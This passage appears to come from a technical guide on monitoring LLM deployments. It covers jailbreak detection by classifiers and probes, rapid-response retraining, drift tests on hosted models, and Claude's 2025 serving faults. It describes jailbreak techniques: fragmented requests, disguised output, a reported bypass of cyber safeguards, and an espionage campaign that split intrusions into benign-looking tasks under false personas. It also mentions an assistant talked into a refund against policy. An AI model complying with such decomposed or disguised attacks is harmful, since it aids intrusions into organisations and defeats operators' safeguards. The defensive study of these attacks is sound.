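The attacks also make the model less useful to the attacker. On a set of difficult science questions, two attacks that combined fragmented requests with disguised output cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in the other. Cunningham and colleagues are worried by this gap because it suggests that attackers could find methods that damage the answers less.

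In tests by human attackers, the separate classifiers let through 13 high-risk attacks in 695,000 queries, and the exchange classifier let through 2 in 226,000. An attack was high-risk if it got more than five of eight forbidden questions answered in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The exchange classifier's rate is less than half that of the separate classifiers, but it is based on only two attacks. At the separate classifiers' rate, attackers would have found about four in 226,000 queries, with about a one in five chance of finding two or fewer. The two systems also guarded different Claude models, though Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this mattered much. Two later systems that also read the whole exchange let through 6 attacks in 767,000 queries, which makes the improvement more convincing.

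### Ten jailbreaks in a million conversations

As with the hallucination grader, precision falls when real cases are rare, and jailbreaks may be much rarer than false answers. Suppose a million conversations include 10 jailbreaks, and a detector catches 90% of jailbreaks. Its false-positive rate, the share of harmless conversations that it flags, is 0.1%:

- It flags 9 of the 10 jailbreaks.
- It also flags 0.1% of the other 999,990 conversations, or about 1,000.
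- Its precision is 9 / 1,009, or about 0.9%.

A team could raise the precision to 50% by cutting the false-positive rate to nine in a million, but a single detector with such a strict threshold would probably miss many attacks. Teams usually add a second review of the flagged conversations instead. If the second reviewer confirms 90% of the real jailbreaks and wrongly confirms 1% of the false alarms, about 8 real cases and 10 false ones remain, and precision rises to 45%.

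That calculation assumes that the second reviewer can easily recognize the false alarms. But they may be hard cases, such as a virology student's homework, that would confuse any reviewer. If the second reviewer wrongly confirms 10% of them, 100 false alarms remain and precision is 7.5%. The two stages should therefore make different mistakes.

The first stage of Anthropic's production system is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the internal values the model already computes while it writes an answer. The probe adds almost no computation. When its score is high enough, the system sends the exchange to an external classifier and combines the two scores. Cunningham and colleagues found that scores from the probe and an external classifier differed more than scores from two external classifiers, and that combining the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone.

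They compared four designs:

| System | High-risk attacks that got through | Computing cost relative to the first row | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 in 695,000 queries | 100% | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 5 in 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe plus classifier | 1 in 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

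The last row is the production version, which Anthropic says uses about 1% of the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4. Anthropic also says the refusal rate has fallen 87% since the first generation, from 0.38% to 0.05%. In the table, however, the older design's refusal rate is only 0.073%, which makes the fall about a third, and both middle designs have lower refusal rates than the production version. The saving in compute is much clearer than the improvement in refusals.

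Anthropic measured the 0.05% final flag rate in a shadow deployment from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, in which the system scored real requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5 alongside normal operation. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic. At these rates, a million exchanges would produce about 55,000 escalations and 500 final flags. If 10 of those exchanges were jailbreaks, at most 10 of the 500 final flags, or 2%, would be correct.

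That precision is tolerable when a flag leads to a refused answer, since the user can rephrase the question. It is far too low for banning users, so a person would need to read the conversation first. At five minutes per conversation, one reviewer could check the 500 flags in about a week, but all 55,000 escalations would take more than two years.

Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system and found no universal jailbreak. However, experts working outside the bounty program used automated tools and substantial effort to find universal jailbreaks in the earlier two-classifier sequence.

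None of these figures measures the share of real jailbreaks that the system misses. The number of misses on live traffic is unknown because an undetected jailbreak leaves an unlabeled trace that looks like any other. A team can estimate how many hallucinations its grader misses by reading random answers, but this doesn't work for jailbreaks at a rate of 10 in a million. If reviewers read 3,000 unflagged conversations and find no jailbreaks, they can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000, or 1,000 in a million. They would need to read about 10 million random conversations to find 100 jailbreaks.

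Correcting the flagged rate for the detector's mistakes doesn't help either. An error of 0.01 percentage points in the estimated false-positive rate would shift the estimated number of jailbreaks by about 110 per million, when the true number is only 10 per million. Teams therefore measure the catch rate on staged attacks and have to guess how closely those resemble real ones.

### From one observed attack to a new detector

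When a team notices a new attack, it can use the record to find similar ones. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how much a defender can learn from very few examples. They used six published attack strategies, including encoded requests and gradually escalating conversations, against three language models, each behind an input classifier.

The defender saw as few as one successful attack per strategy. A language model summarized how the attack worked, then wrote up to 1,000 imitations per strategy with other forbidden aims. Peng and colleagues trained the input classifier on these imitations and on harmless queries, then set its threshold so that it refused as often as before. They tested it with aims that didn't appear in training.

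With one example per strategy, the retrained classifier cut the success rate of similar attacks by 99.6% and of altered versions by 93.6%. When Peng and colleagues trained on 1,000 imitations, about 1.3% of attacks across both tests still succeeded, compared with 12% when they trained on repeated copies of the original attack. Text-matching rules written by a language model also stopped most of the similar attacks, but were much less effective against the altered ones.

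The altered attacks were variants of the same six strategies, such as versions with an added disguise or a different code. The 93.6% therefore doesn't measure how well the classifier would handle a wholly new strategy. The refusal results may also be too favorable, because the harmless queries for training and testing came from the same public collection. Most importantly, the experiment assumes that someone can recognize a successful attack after the fact, since the method needs an example from which to generate variants. Peng and colleagues add that the method suits cases where each failure does little harm, since the defender learns from attacks that have already worked.

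A small team can use the same method. Suppose the shop finds a trace in which a customer talked the assistant into a refund against the rules. A reviewer labels it, and a model writes variants with other products and excuses. The team trains a detector on some of the variants and puts the rest in an evaluation dataset, along with ordinary refund requests. It then runs an experiment to compare the old and new detectors on that dataset. The dataset needs many ordinary requests. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a sample of 1,000 would produce about one false alarm, too few to show whether the rate has doubled. The shop's 40,000 monthly conversations would produce about 40 false alarms.

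Anthropic released its Fable 5 model on June 9, 2026. Three days later, the US government imposed export controls after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed the model's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and restored access on July 1. The classifier also flags harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic gave no figure for that increase or for how often the classifier blocks altered versions of the technique.

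Experts disagreed on whether the Amazon finding was a jailbreak. Katie Moussouris, the head of the security company Luta Security, reviewed the government's report at Anthropic's request. In comments that the software developer Simon Willison quoted that month, she argued that the requests were ordinary defensive work and that the model behaved as intended. Anthropic called the finding a borderline case and found that weaker models could identify the same flaws. If Moussouris is right, the new training examples included legitimate requests labeled as attacks, and a detector trained on them will learn to block defenders' requests.

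Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on four criteria: how much they let an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many tasks they work for, how little effort they need, and how easily others can obtain them. Storing these scores with each example would let a team separate trivial bypasses from serious ones when it counts failures.

Anthropic later relaxed other safeguards. At launch, Fable 5's safeguards blocked almost all biology questions and passed them to a less capable model. In August, the company rewrote the biology constitution to describe permitted uses in more detail and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that this cut biology questions passed to the weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests. In September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported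 that some users could also see about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session.

Such drops come from a change in the detector, as with a new hallucination grader, and not from a change in what users ask, so the team has to record the classifier version with each verdict. Anthropic says it verified that the new biology classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research content, but it didn't publish catch rates from before and after the change.

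### Harmless requests that add up to an attack

A classifier that reads one exchange at a time will struggle when no single exchange looks harmful. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports such a case. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Some of the intrusions succeeded, according to The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025). Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group and banned the accounts.

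According to MITRE, a nonprofit that keeps a public catalogue of attack methods, the operators broke the attacks into discrete tasks and gave Claude false personas. They presented the work as defensive testing by a security company. Companies routinely hire testers to examine their systems, so a request to check one server for weaknesses may be legitimate. But a reviewer who reads all of an account's activity can see the same sequence, from surveying systems to copying data, at one unrelated organization after another.

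To see that pattern, a team needs an identifier that links conversations from the same account. The conversation identifier in the OpenTelemetry conventions is too narrow, because an attacker can start a new conversation for each task. Sampling can also remove most of the evidence. If an account makes 200 requests and the team keeps a random 2% of traces, about four remain. The team also has to keep the text of the requests long enough to compare them, which raises the privacy questions covered in a later section.

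Even with complete records, real security companies will cause false alarms because they go through many of the same steps as attackers. Their clients have agreed to the work, but Wang and colleagues found that agent logs seldom record permission, so a reviewer may have to ask the customer for a contract.

Almost all the public evidence about the 2025 campaign comes from Anthropic. The certification company AI CERTs says some researchers urge caution because there has been little independent validation. MITRE's entry isn't independent confirmation if it relies on Anthropic's findings. The best-known figure is also vague. *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large scale AI orchestrated cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, says Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation, while AI CERTs writes of up to 90% of "tactical steps". An agent can run dozens of commands for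 each human decision, so counting steps makes it look more independent than looking at who made the important choices would. The doubts about this figure concern the AI's autonomy more than the monitoring problem, which arises whenever people split an attack into parts.

Anthropic's newer account, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), has more that outsiders can check. It covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and says that the 2025 way of working has spread to every class of attacker the company investigated. In one case, a Russian espionage operation against more than 20 organizations used software that automatically rebuilt its tools when security products detected them. Anthropic names the malware and lists technical signs that defenders can search for. Microsoft had separately described one of the group's methods in July 2026.

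Stolen keys complicate review by account. In one case from the same report, criminals stole a company's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organizations. A reviewer judging the whole account would see the company's legitimate requests mixed with the criminals', and banning the account would cut off a victim. Comparing each week's activity with the account's own past would be more useful here than comparing it with other customers' activity.

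Review by account can also be too slow. In one intrusion, the attackers went from one stolen login token to full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours. A daily review would have found the pattern only after the attack, though it could still have protected the next target.

Investigating whole accounts can improve the faster checks. Anthropic summarized the activity of 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, then used the findings to update its classifiers and probes. Those accounts are a useful source of training examples, but they include only people Anthropic caught, so a detector trained on them may miss attackers who work differently. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models in the period its 2026 report covers. The reason could be strong safeguards, the short time since Fable 5's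 release in June, or a failure to notice attackers.

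## Drift: repeating the same tests on GPT-4 and other hosted models

A change to the grader or classifier can shift measured rates of hallucination or misuse. The model behind an application can also change, and if a provider hosts it, the team using it may not be notified. The team can check for such changes by asking the model the same questions at intervals and comparing the scores.

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, ran the same tests on the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. They kept OpenAI's default system prompt and set the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, to a low 0.1. The first version of the paper covered four tasks and reported that GPT-4 had become much worse at two of them, recognizing prime numbers and writing code that runs. Some headlines said ChatGPT was getting stupider. Zou told Scientific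 American (*Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*) that it was very hard to say whether either model was better or worse in general.

### A test with only one right answer

In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023), the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor found that the test used about 500 numbers, all of them prime, so a model that answered "prime" every time would have scored 100%. They tried the same models on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. The March version of GPT-4 nearly always called these prime, and the June version nearly always called them composite. GPT-3.5 had switched in the opposite direction. They concluded that all four models were mostly guessing, and that a change in the default answer had looked like a loss of ability.

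The final version of the paper, from October 2023, covers eight tasks, and its prime-number test uses 1,000 numbers, half of them composite. GPT-4's accuracy still falls, from 84.0% for the March version to 51.1%. A model that always gave the same answer would score 50% on this set, so the March version must have been doing more than that.

It may not have been doing much better, though, because the two groups chose very different composites. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from the range 1,000 to 20,000, where about two-thirds of composites are even or end in 5. Narayanan and Kapoor left out every number with a factor below 30, precisely to rule out shortcuts such as checking the last digit. Only about 5% of the composites in that range would qualify. Some simple rules would score as follows:

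| Rule | 500 primes | Final set of 1,000 | Composites with no factor below 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer "prime" | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Always answer "composite" | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Answer "composite" if the number is even or ends in 5, otherwise "prime" | 100% | 84% | 0% |

The last rule scores 84% on the final set, the same as GPT-4 did in March. GPT-4 may have relied on the last digit, which would explain why it did well on one set and seemed to guess on the other, but the matching score doesn't prove this. The June version's results were close to the second row. The paper's breakdown of its answers implies that it correctly identified 99.8% of the composites and 2.4% of the primes.

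By June, GPT-4 had also mostly stopped following the prompt's instruction to think step by step. It wrote about 638 characters per answer in March and about four in June, just enough for "[No]". Asking for steps had raised accuracy by 24 percentage points in March but made no real difference in June. Narayanan and Kapoor also found that the steps had disappeared, but doubted that they had ever helped much, since the March model often listed the possible divisors without dividing by any of them. Chen and colleagues inspected eight of the March answers by hand and judged the logic mostly sound, with some slips in arithmetic, such as a claim that 4323 is not divisible by 3.

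The code test used 50 easy programming problems and counted an answer as correct only if an online judge accepted it exactly as the model wrote it. GPT-4's score fell from 52% to 10% in June. By then the model had started to put formatting marks around its code, probably so that it would display properly in a chat window, and the judge rejected answers that contained them. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the first version of the paper included no check of whether the code itself was right. The final version includes one, and with the extra text removed, GPT-4's score rises from 52% to 70%.

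Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capability from its behavior, meaning what it does in response to a particular prompt. They found no evidence that GPT-4 had lost capability, but they agreed that its behavior had changed and that such changes can break products. A program that ran GPT-4's code directly would have failed far more often in June than in March, even though the code had probably not got worse. In contrast, GPT-4's score rose from 1.2% to 37.8% when it was used in an agent that answered questions by searching Wikipedia. Chen and colleagues suspect this was partly because the March version often ignored the format the agent's software expected.

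A team that keeps an evaluation dataset can avoid both problems with fairly little effort. If the shop's dataset contains only refund requests that the assistant should refuse, a new model that refuses everyone would score 100%. The dataset also needs requests that deserve a refund, and the team should report the two groups separately, because an average can hide a switch from one kind of error to the other. It should include some close cases, such as returns on day 29 and day 31, since a model can get day 5 and day 200 right without applying the policy precisely. Each experiment run should store the raw answers; Chen and colleagues could rescore the code only because they still had the full text. The team should also score the format of an answer separately from its content.

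### Is a fall of four points real?

The fall from 84.0% to 51.1% on 1,000 questions is far too large to be chance. Most changes that a team sees are much smaller. Suppose the shop runs 500 questions in May and another 500 of the same kind in June, and accuracy falls from 84% to 80%, or from 420 correct answers to 400. A z-score compares this gap with the gap that chance alone would typically produce:

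z = (0.84 − 0.80) / √(0.82 × 0.18 × (1/500 + 1/500)) = 0.04 / 0.0243 ≈ 1.65

Here 0.82 is the accuracy over both months combined, and 0.18 is the error rate. By convention, analysts look for a z-score of at least 1.96 in either direction, which chance would produce about one time in twenty. A score of 1.65 or more in either direction occurs about one time in ten when nothing has changed, so this fall isn't clear evidence of drift.

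The result doesn't show that accuracy was stable either, because a test of this size would detect a real four-point drop less than 40% of the time. For an 80% chance of detecting it, the shop would need about 1,450 questions in each month. The improvement in GPT-4's code is also doubtful, because the same formula gives a z-score of only about 1.8 for a rise from 52% to 70% on 50 problems.

Asking the same questions both times makes the comparison more precise, because the team can see which answers changed. Suppose accuracy falls from 84% to 80%, a net loss of 20 correct answers. For paired answers, z is the net loss divided by the square root of the number of answers that switched between right and wrong. If 60 answers went from right to wrong and 40 from wrong to right, z is 20/√100, or 2.0. If only 24 answers switched, 22 of them for the worse, z is about 4.1.

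Some answers will change between runs even if the model stays the same. Chen and colleagues found that 27% of GPT-3.5's answers to an opinion survey differed between March and June. When they ran each version twice, the March version's answers differed on 2.8% of questions and the June version's on 7.0%. Without those repeat runs, a reader couldn't tell how much of the 27% was ordinary randomness.

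Frequent testing also makes false alarms more likely. If the shop tests a fresh sample every day and raises an alarm whenever z passes 1.96, it has about a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days. *Who Drifted* (2026) criticizes repeated testing in grader monitoring, where teams often rerun the same test each time a new result arrives. The paper recommends e-values, which work like a bet against the claim that nothing has changed. The bettor starts with 1 unit, and each new result raises or lowers the total. If nothing has changed, the total doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often the team checks. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) uses the same idea to monitor a hosted model with a fixed set of prompts.

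These cautions apply to *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026), a recent public version of the 2023 exercise. It put about 105 short tests to 16 hosted models, most of them daily, for around $50 per full run. The scores moved enough from day to day to change the ranking, but no model showed a steady trend over two weeks in August. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 73% and GPT-5.5 averaged 72%, a gap of about one question, so they should be expected to swap places.

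In a July trial, GPT-5.6 Sol's score dipped slightly between the 26th and the 27th, and OpenAI announced changes to the model on the 29th. The dip may reflect those changes, but it was small and the test had few questions, so the evidence is weak. The formatting problem from 2023 also returned. The tests require an exact match, and Anthropic's models often added reasoning to correct answers, which were then counted as wrong.

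### Has the provider changed the model?

OpenAI labelled the two versions of GPT-4 with different dates, so a developer could choose the March version and keep using it until OpenAI withdrew it. A change is harder to detect when the model's name stays the same. Accuracy tests are expensive, and they miss any change that doesn't affect the number of right answers. Newer methods test whether the answers still come from the same distribution, meaning that each possible answer is as likely as before.

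Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect one set of answers from a trusted reference and another from the service under test. The reference can be a copy of the model that the tester runs, or the same service at an earlier date. They then calculate the maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of the distance between the two sets:

discrepancy = average similarity of two reference answers + average similarity of two service answers − 2 × average similarity of one answer from each

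The test measures the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which they have the same token. Suppose that two reference answers match at 12 positions on average, two service answers at 14, and a reference answer and a service answer at 10. The discrepancy is 12 + 14 − (2 × 10), or 6. If both sets came from the same distribution, the three averages would be about equal and the discrepancy would be close to zero. To judge whether 6 is large, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and see how often the shuffled sets give a value at least as high.

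With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting models that Gao and colleagues had altered by storing their weights less precisely or by watermarking their text. They then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and found that 11 gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the providers, whose services all passed. The paper discloses this and says no provider saw the results before publication. A difference doesn't necessarily mean worse answers, since the discrepancy between two services was only moderately correlated with the gap between their scores on a coding test.

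Some providers return the probabilities of the most likely next tokens along with the text, and these carry much more information than the text alone. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that sends the single letter "x", asks for one token back, and records the probabilities returned with it. These vary slightly between identical requests, partly because providers process different customers' requests together, so the method compares averages over many requests. In the laboratory, it could detect a single step of additional training.

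The study tracked 189 services for up to several months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with published weights, where users might expect stability. It found none in 19 OpenAI services. No provider confirmed a particular change, though Nebius AI said it makes changes regularly. At least one alert was probably trivial, because the tokens' spelling changed but their probabilities didn't. The method also requires services to return token probabilities, which only 23% of the reachable services on OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, did.

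*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up method that needs only the model's text output. It searches for "border inputs", prompts for which the two most likely first words are almost equally probable. At temperature zero, most prompts give the same first word every time, but border inputs can give either of two, and even a tiny change to the model can break the tie. Three samples of an evenly tied prompt will all agree a quarter of the time by chance, so the researchers monitored five prompts per service and counted only shifts that lasted at least four days. One of the eight changes they found matched a public notice that Together AI had redirected requests for a small Mistral model to an entirely different model.

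| Method | Services watched or tested | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, 2024 | 31, once each | 11 differed from the published weights | Under $1 per test |
| Token probabilities, 2025 | 189, hourly | 37 suspected changes on 29 services | $0.14 a year per service |
| Border inputs, 2026 | 53, daily for 23 days | 8 changed | $0.52 a year per service if run hourly |

The 11 in the first row differed from a reference, while the others changed over time, so the shares aren't comparable. The yearly costs also assume different prices. At the prices behind the $0.14 figure, hourly use of the border-input method would cost about $2.20, compared with $146 for the 2024 test in its original form. All these sums are small next to the cost of 1,450 graded answers a month. It makes sense to run a cheap detector all the time and the full evaluation dataset when the detector raises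 an alarm.

Detectors that use few queries work less well when only some requests go to a different model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) calculates that if the affected share falls from 10% to 1%, a tester needs ten times as many queries in the best case and a hundred times as many in the worst. This matters for faults as well as fraud, since the serving faults in Claude in 2025, covered in the next section, affected only part of the traffic.

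The newest work, from October 2026, covers partial model swaps and legitimate changes of settings. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask a service 250 times to pick from a short list of letters, numbers or colors, because models differ in which options they pick most often. The test costs less than five cents and reliably distinguished 16 models when one fully replaced another. But a new system prompt or setting could also trigger an alarm even when the model hadn't changed.

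*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to distinguish different settings from a partial swap. Different settings tend to make all the answers a little more or less typical of the model, whereas a partial swap adds a few very untypical ones. The method scores each answer with a local copy of the claimed model, adjusts for the overall shift, and counts the remaining outliers. With 200 requests, it had at least a 69% chance of detecting a 10% swap in 13 of 16 trials, and its false-positive rate was at most 6.9% on 26 honest services. The 2024 test detected none of the 10% swaps in the same comparison. API-TAIL also missed the swap every time in one trial, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model. It can't check GPT-4 or Claude, because outsiders don't have their weights.

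A new model or a new setting can change what customers read, so the distinction between them matters less to the shop than to someone accusing a provider of fraud.

### When the users change instead

All the tests so far repeat the same questions, so they can't detect input drift, a change in what customers ask about. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists inputs as one of several places where change can enter a deployed system, along with the model, the document search, the tools and the refusal rules.

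The evidence for input drift is in the traces, provided the team has turned on text capture. The simplest approach is to have a classifier assign each conversation a topic and compare the shares from month to month. A common summary is the Population Stability Index (PSI). For each topic, the team subtracts the old share from the new one and multiplies the result by the natural logarithm of new divided by old, then adds up the topics. Suppose the shop starts selling abroad in February:

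| Topic | Share in January | Share in March | Contribution to PSI | Answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 50% | 45% | 0.005 | 95% |
| Returns | 30% | 27% | 0.003 | 90% |
| Product advice | 19% | 18% | 0.001 | 90% |
| Customs charges | 1% | 10% | 0.207 | 40% |

The index is about 0.22, nearly all of it from customs charges. As a rule of thumb, analysts often consider a value above 0.1 worth investigating and one above 0.25 a major shift. The assistant's accuracy on each topic is the same in March as in January, yet the share of customers who get a correct answer falls from 92% to about 87%. The assistant would still score 92% on an evaluation dataset of 500 questions in January's proportions, which would contain five about customs.

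Now suppose the assistant answers 95% of customs questions correctly. The index is still 0.22, but overall accuracy is about 93% in both months. The team therefore can't judge the quality of the answers from the size of an input shift alone and has to grade a sample from the topic that grew.

Fixed topics can miss changes within a topic, such as customers starting to ask about returns in Spanish. To detect these changes, a team can use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that similar texts get similar lists. The discrepancy formula above works here, with the closeness of two embeddings as the measure of similarity and January's questions as the reference. Comparing embeddings detects more kinds of change than comparing topics, but the result is harder to interpret. If the shop's app starts adding a greeting to every message, all the embeddings may move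 even though customers want the same things, so someone has to read examples from the part of the data that moved. The team also has to use the same embedding model and topic classifier for both months, or rerun the new ones on the old traces, for the same reason as with graders.

*The Dice Roll Method* (2026) notes that the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test has become the standard in monitoring tools for plain numbers such as message length. The test finds the largest gap between two cumulative curves. If 60% of January's messages were under 50 words and only 45% of March's were, the gap at that point is 15 percentage points. With 40,000 messages in each month, a gap of one point would be statistically significant, so the shop should set its alarm by the size of the gap rather than by statistical significance.

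*RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models, recommends testing each update on two datasets: a long-term one and a fresh one that reflects changed conditions. The shop could keep its 500 January questions for comparing versions and add a new sample of labeled traces each month, with enough traces from small topics to grade each topic separately. For each update, *RADE* also measures how often the old and new versions produce different outcomes for the same request, for example when one answers it and the other passes it to a person. A changed outcome may be an improvement, so the team needs to read those requests to judge whether the update is worse. The measure also misses cases where a wrong answer replaces a right one. If the assistant starts wrongly telling customers about a 60-day limit, the outcome is still "answer".

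## Three serving faults in Claude, August and September 2025

A hosted model's answers can change even if the provider doesn't change the model, because they also depend on the servers and software that run it. Anthropic had three faults of this kind in August and September 2025. Each affected only some requests, so many users saw normal answers while others complained that Claude had got worse. The fullest account is Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published on September 17.

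Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs. It sells access directly and through the cloud services Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. Users are supposed to get equally good answers regardless of chip or service, but each kind of chip needs its own optimizations.

| Fault | Models | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | From August 5; first fix on September 4 |
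| Corrupted output on TPUs | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 | August 25 to 28 |
| | Sonnet 4 | August 25 to September 2 |
| Compiler fault on TPUs | Haiku 3.5 | August 26 to September 4 |
| | Possibly Opus 3 and some Sonnet 4 requests | From August 26; removed from Opus 3 on September 12 |

### Short requests on long-context servers

A context window is the amount of text a model can take into account at once. Anthropic had configured separate servers for an upcoming version of Sonnet 4 with a million-token window. From August 5, a routing error sent about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to those servers, and the answers were worse. Anthropic doesn't explain why the servers handled short requests badly. On August 29, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, sent many more short requests there. In the worst hour, on August 31, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

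Misrouting was much rarer on the cloud services. It peaked at 0.18% of requests on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Vertex AI.

Anthropic's routing is "sticky", meaning that the server that answers a request will probably get the follow-ups too. Providers often do this so that a server can reuse its work on the earlier part of a conversation. Suppose 1,000 conversations have ten requests each, and 80 of the 10,000 requests go to the wrong servers. If the system routed every request separately, those 80 would be spread over about 77 conversations. With perfectly sticky routing, they would be all the requests in 8 conversations. The misrouted share is 0.8% either way, but with sticky routing a few users get worse answers throughout their conversations.

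About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message. The share of users can be this high even when the share of misrouted requests is small, because a regular user starts many sessions in a month and each could reach a wrong server. At a misrouting rate of 0.8%, a user would need about 45 sessions for a 30% chance of at least one misrouting. At the worst hour's rate of 16%, two sessions would give a 29% chance. A user with one misrouted message and a user who lost a day's work each count once in the 30% figure, so it can't show how many people had serious trouble.

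### Two faults in choosing the next token

To generate text, a language model gives each possible next token a probability. The serving software then draws a token at random, usually after discarding the least likely ones. The other two faults occurred at this stage.

On August 25, Anthropic misconfigured its TPU servers, and an optimization meant to speed them up occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very rare. Some users who asked a question in English found a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer. Others got code with obvious syntax errors.

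The history of the compiler fault goes back to December 2024, when Anthropic discovered that its TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero, the setting at which the model should always choose that token. The model calculated probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates programmers' code into instructions for the chip, converted some steps to more precise 32-bit numbers. If the two most likely tokens have probabilities of 0.4012 and 0.4008, the first is ahead in 32 bits, but both round to about 0.4004 in the model's 16-bit format. Steps running at different precisions can then disagree about which token is most probable, and the software can drop it.

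On August 26, 2025, Anthropic deployed a rewrite that dealt with the precision problem and removed its earlier workaround as no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding a second fault, in a shortcut for quickly finding the most probable tokens. The shortcut was supposed to be inexact only about very unlikely tokens, but with certain model configurations and batch sizes it returned completely wrong results. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and switching on debugging tools could change the outcome.

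If the web shop's assistant had run on an affected model, it might have been 97% likely to write that the shop accepts returns for "30" days. With that token gone, the software would have had to choose a less likely one, such as "60". The trace would contain the correct policy, the usual model name and a normal finish reason, so a reviewer would probably conclude that the model had misread the policy.

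Anthropic replaced the shortcut with an exact but slightly less efficient method. It also denied ever lowering quality because of demand, time of day or server load. The causes of the three faults are consistent with that denial, though both token faults involved code meant to make Claude run faster.

### Why the checks missed the faults

Anthropic's usual checks included benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks by engineers, and it deployed changes to a small group first. The benchmarks didn't show the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. For instance, a coding agent might write a syntax error, then fix it after running the program and seeing the error message. It would still get full marks on a benchmark that scores only the finished program, but the user waits longer and pays for more tokens. Recording the number of steps per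 solved task would show some of that harm.

Some earlier tests may also have bypassed the routing that users' requests went through. Anthropic's later promise to run evaluations continuously on "true production systems" to catch problems like the routing error suggests this. If so, adding more cases to those tests would not have exposed the error.

Complaints began in early August, but at first Anthropic couldn't distinguish them from normal variation in user feedback. It opened an investigation late that month. The faults produced different symptoms on different platforms at different rates, so the reports didn't point to one cause. When complaints jumped on August 29, engineers didn't immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change, which had seemed routine. Anthropic's privacy controls also limited when engineers could read conversations, especially those that users hadn't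 submitted as feedback, so they often couldn't examine the exchanges they needed to reproduce a fault.

Anthropic did notice one problem fairly quickly. Willison (2025) quotes a notice in which Anthropic blamed an update to its serving software for 56.5 hours of lower quality in Opus 4.1, ending early on August 28. The dates match those of the corrupted output, so this was probably the same fault. If so, the fault continued in Sonnet 4 for five days after Anthropic removed it from Opus 4.1.

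It remains uncertain whether the compiler fault affected Sonnet 4. On September 9, Anthropic wrote in *Model output quality* (2025), the incident log on its status page, that the fault had affected some Sonnet 4 requests. Eight days later, the company reported that it had been unable to reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4 and had removed the code there as a precaution. According to the log, detailed reports from users helped isolate the faults.

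### How an average dilutes a partial fault

Anthropic hasn't published success rates for misrouted requests, so suppose that misrouting cuts the success rate from 90% to 60%. The fall in the overall average is the affected share multiplied by the loss:

- At 0.8% of traffic, 0.008 × 30 = 0.24 percentage points.
- At 16% of traffic, 0.16 × 30 = 4.8 percentage points.

A test of 1,000 cases has a standard error, the typical size of its chance error, of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000), or about 0.95 points. The 4.8-point fall is five times as large, so a test during the worst hour would probably have revealed it. The 0.24-point fall is a quarter of the standard error. A team comparing two separate sets of cases would need about 250,000 in each to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

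Here too, asking the same questions both times and counting only those whose scores changed between right and wrong makes the comparison more precise. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) used this method with roughly 20,000 questions in *When LLMs get significantly worse* and detected a loss of about 0.3 points in a compressed version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

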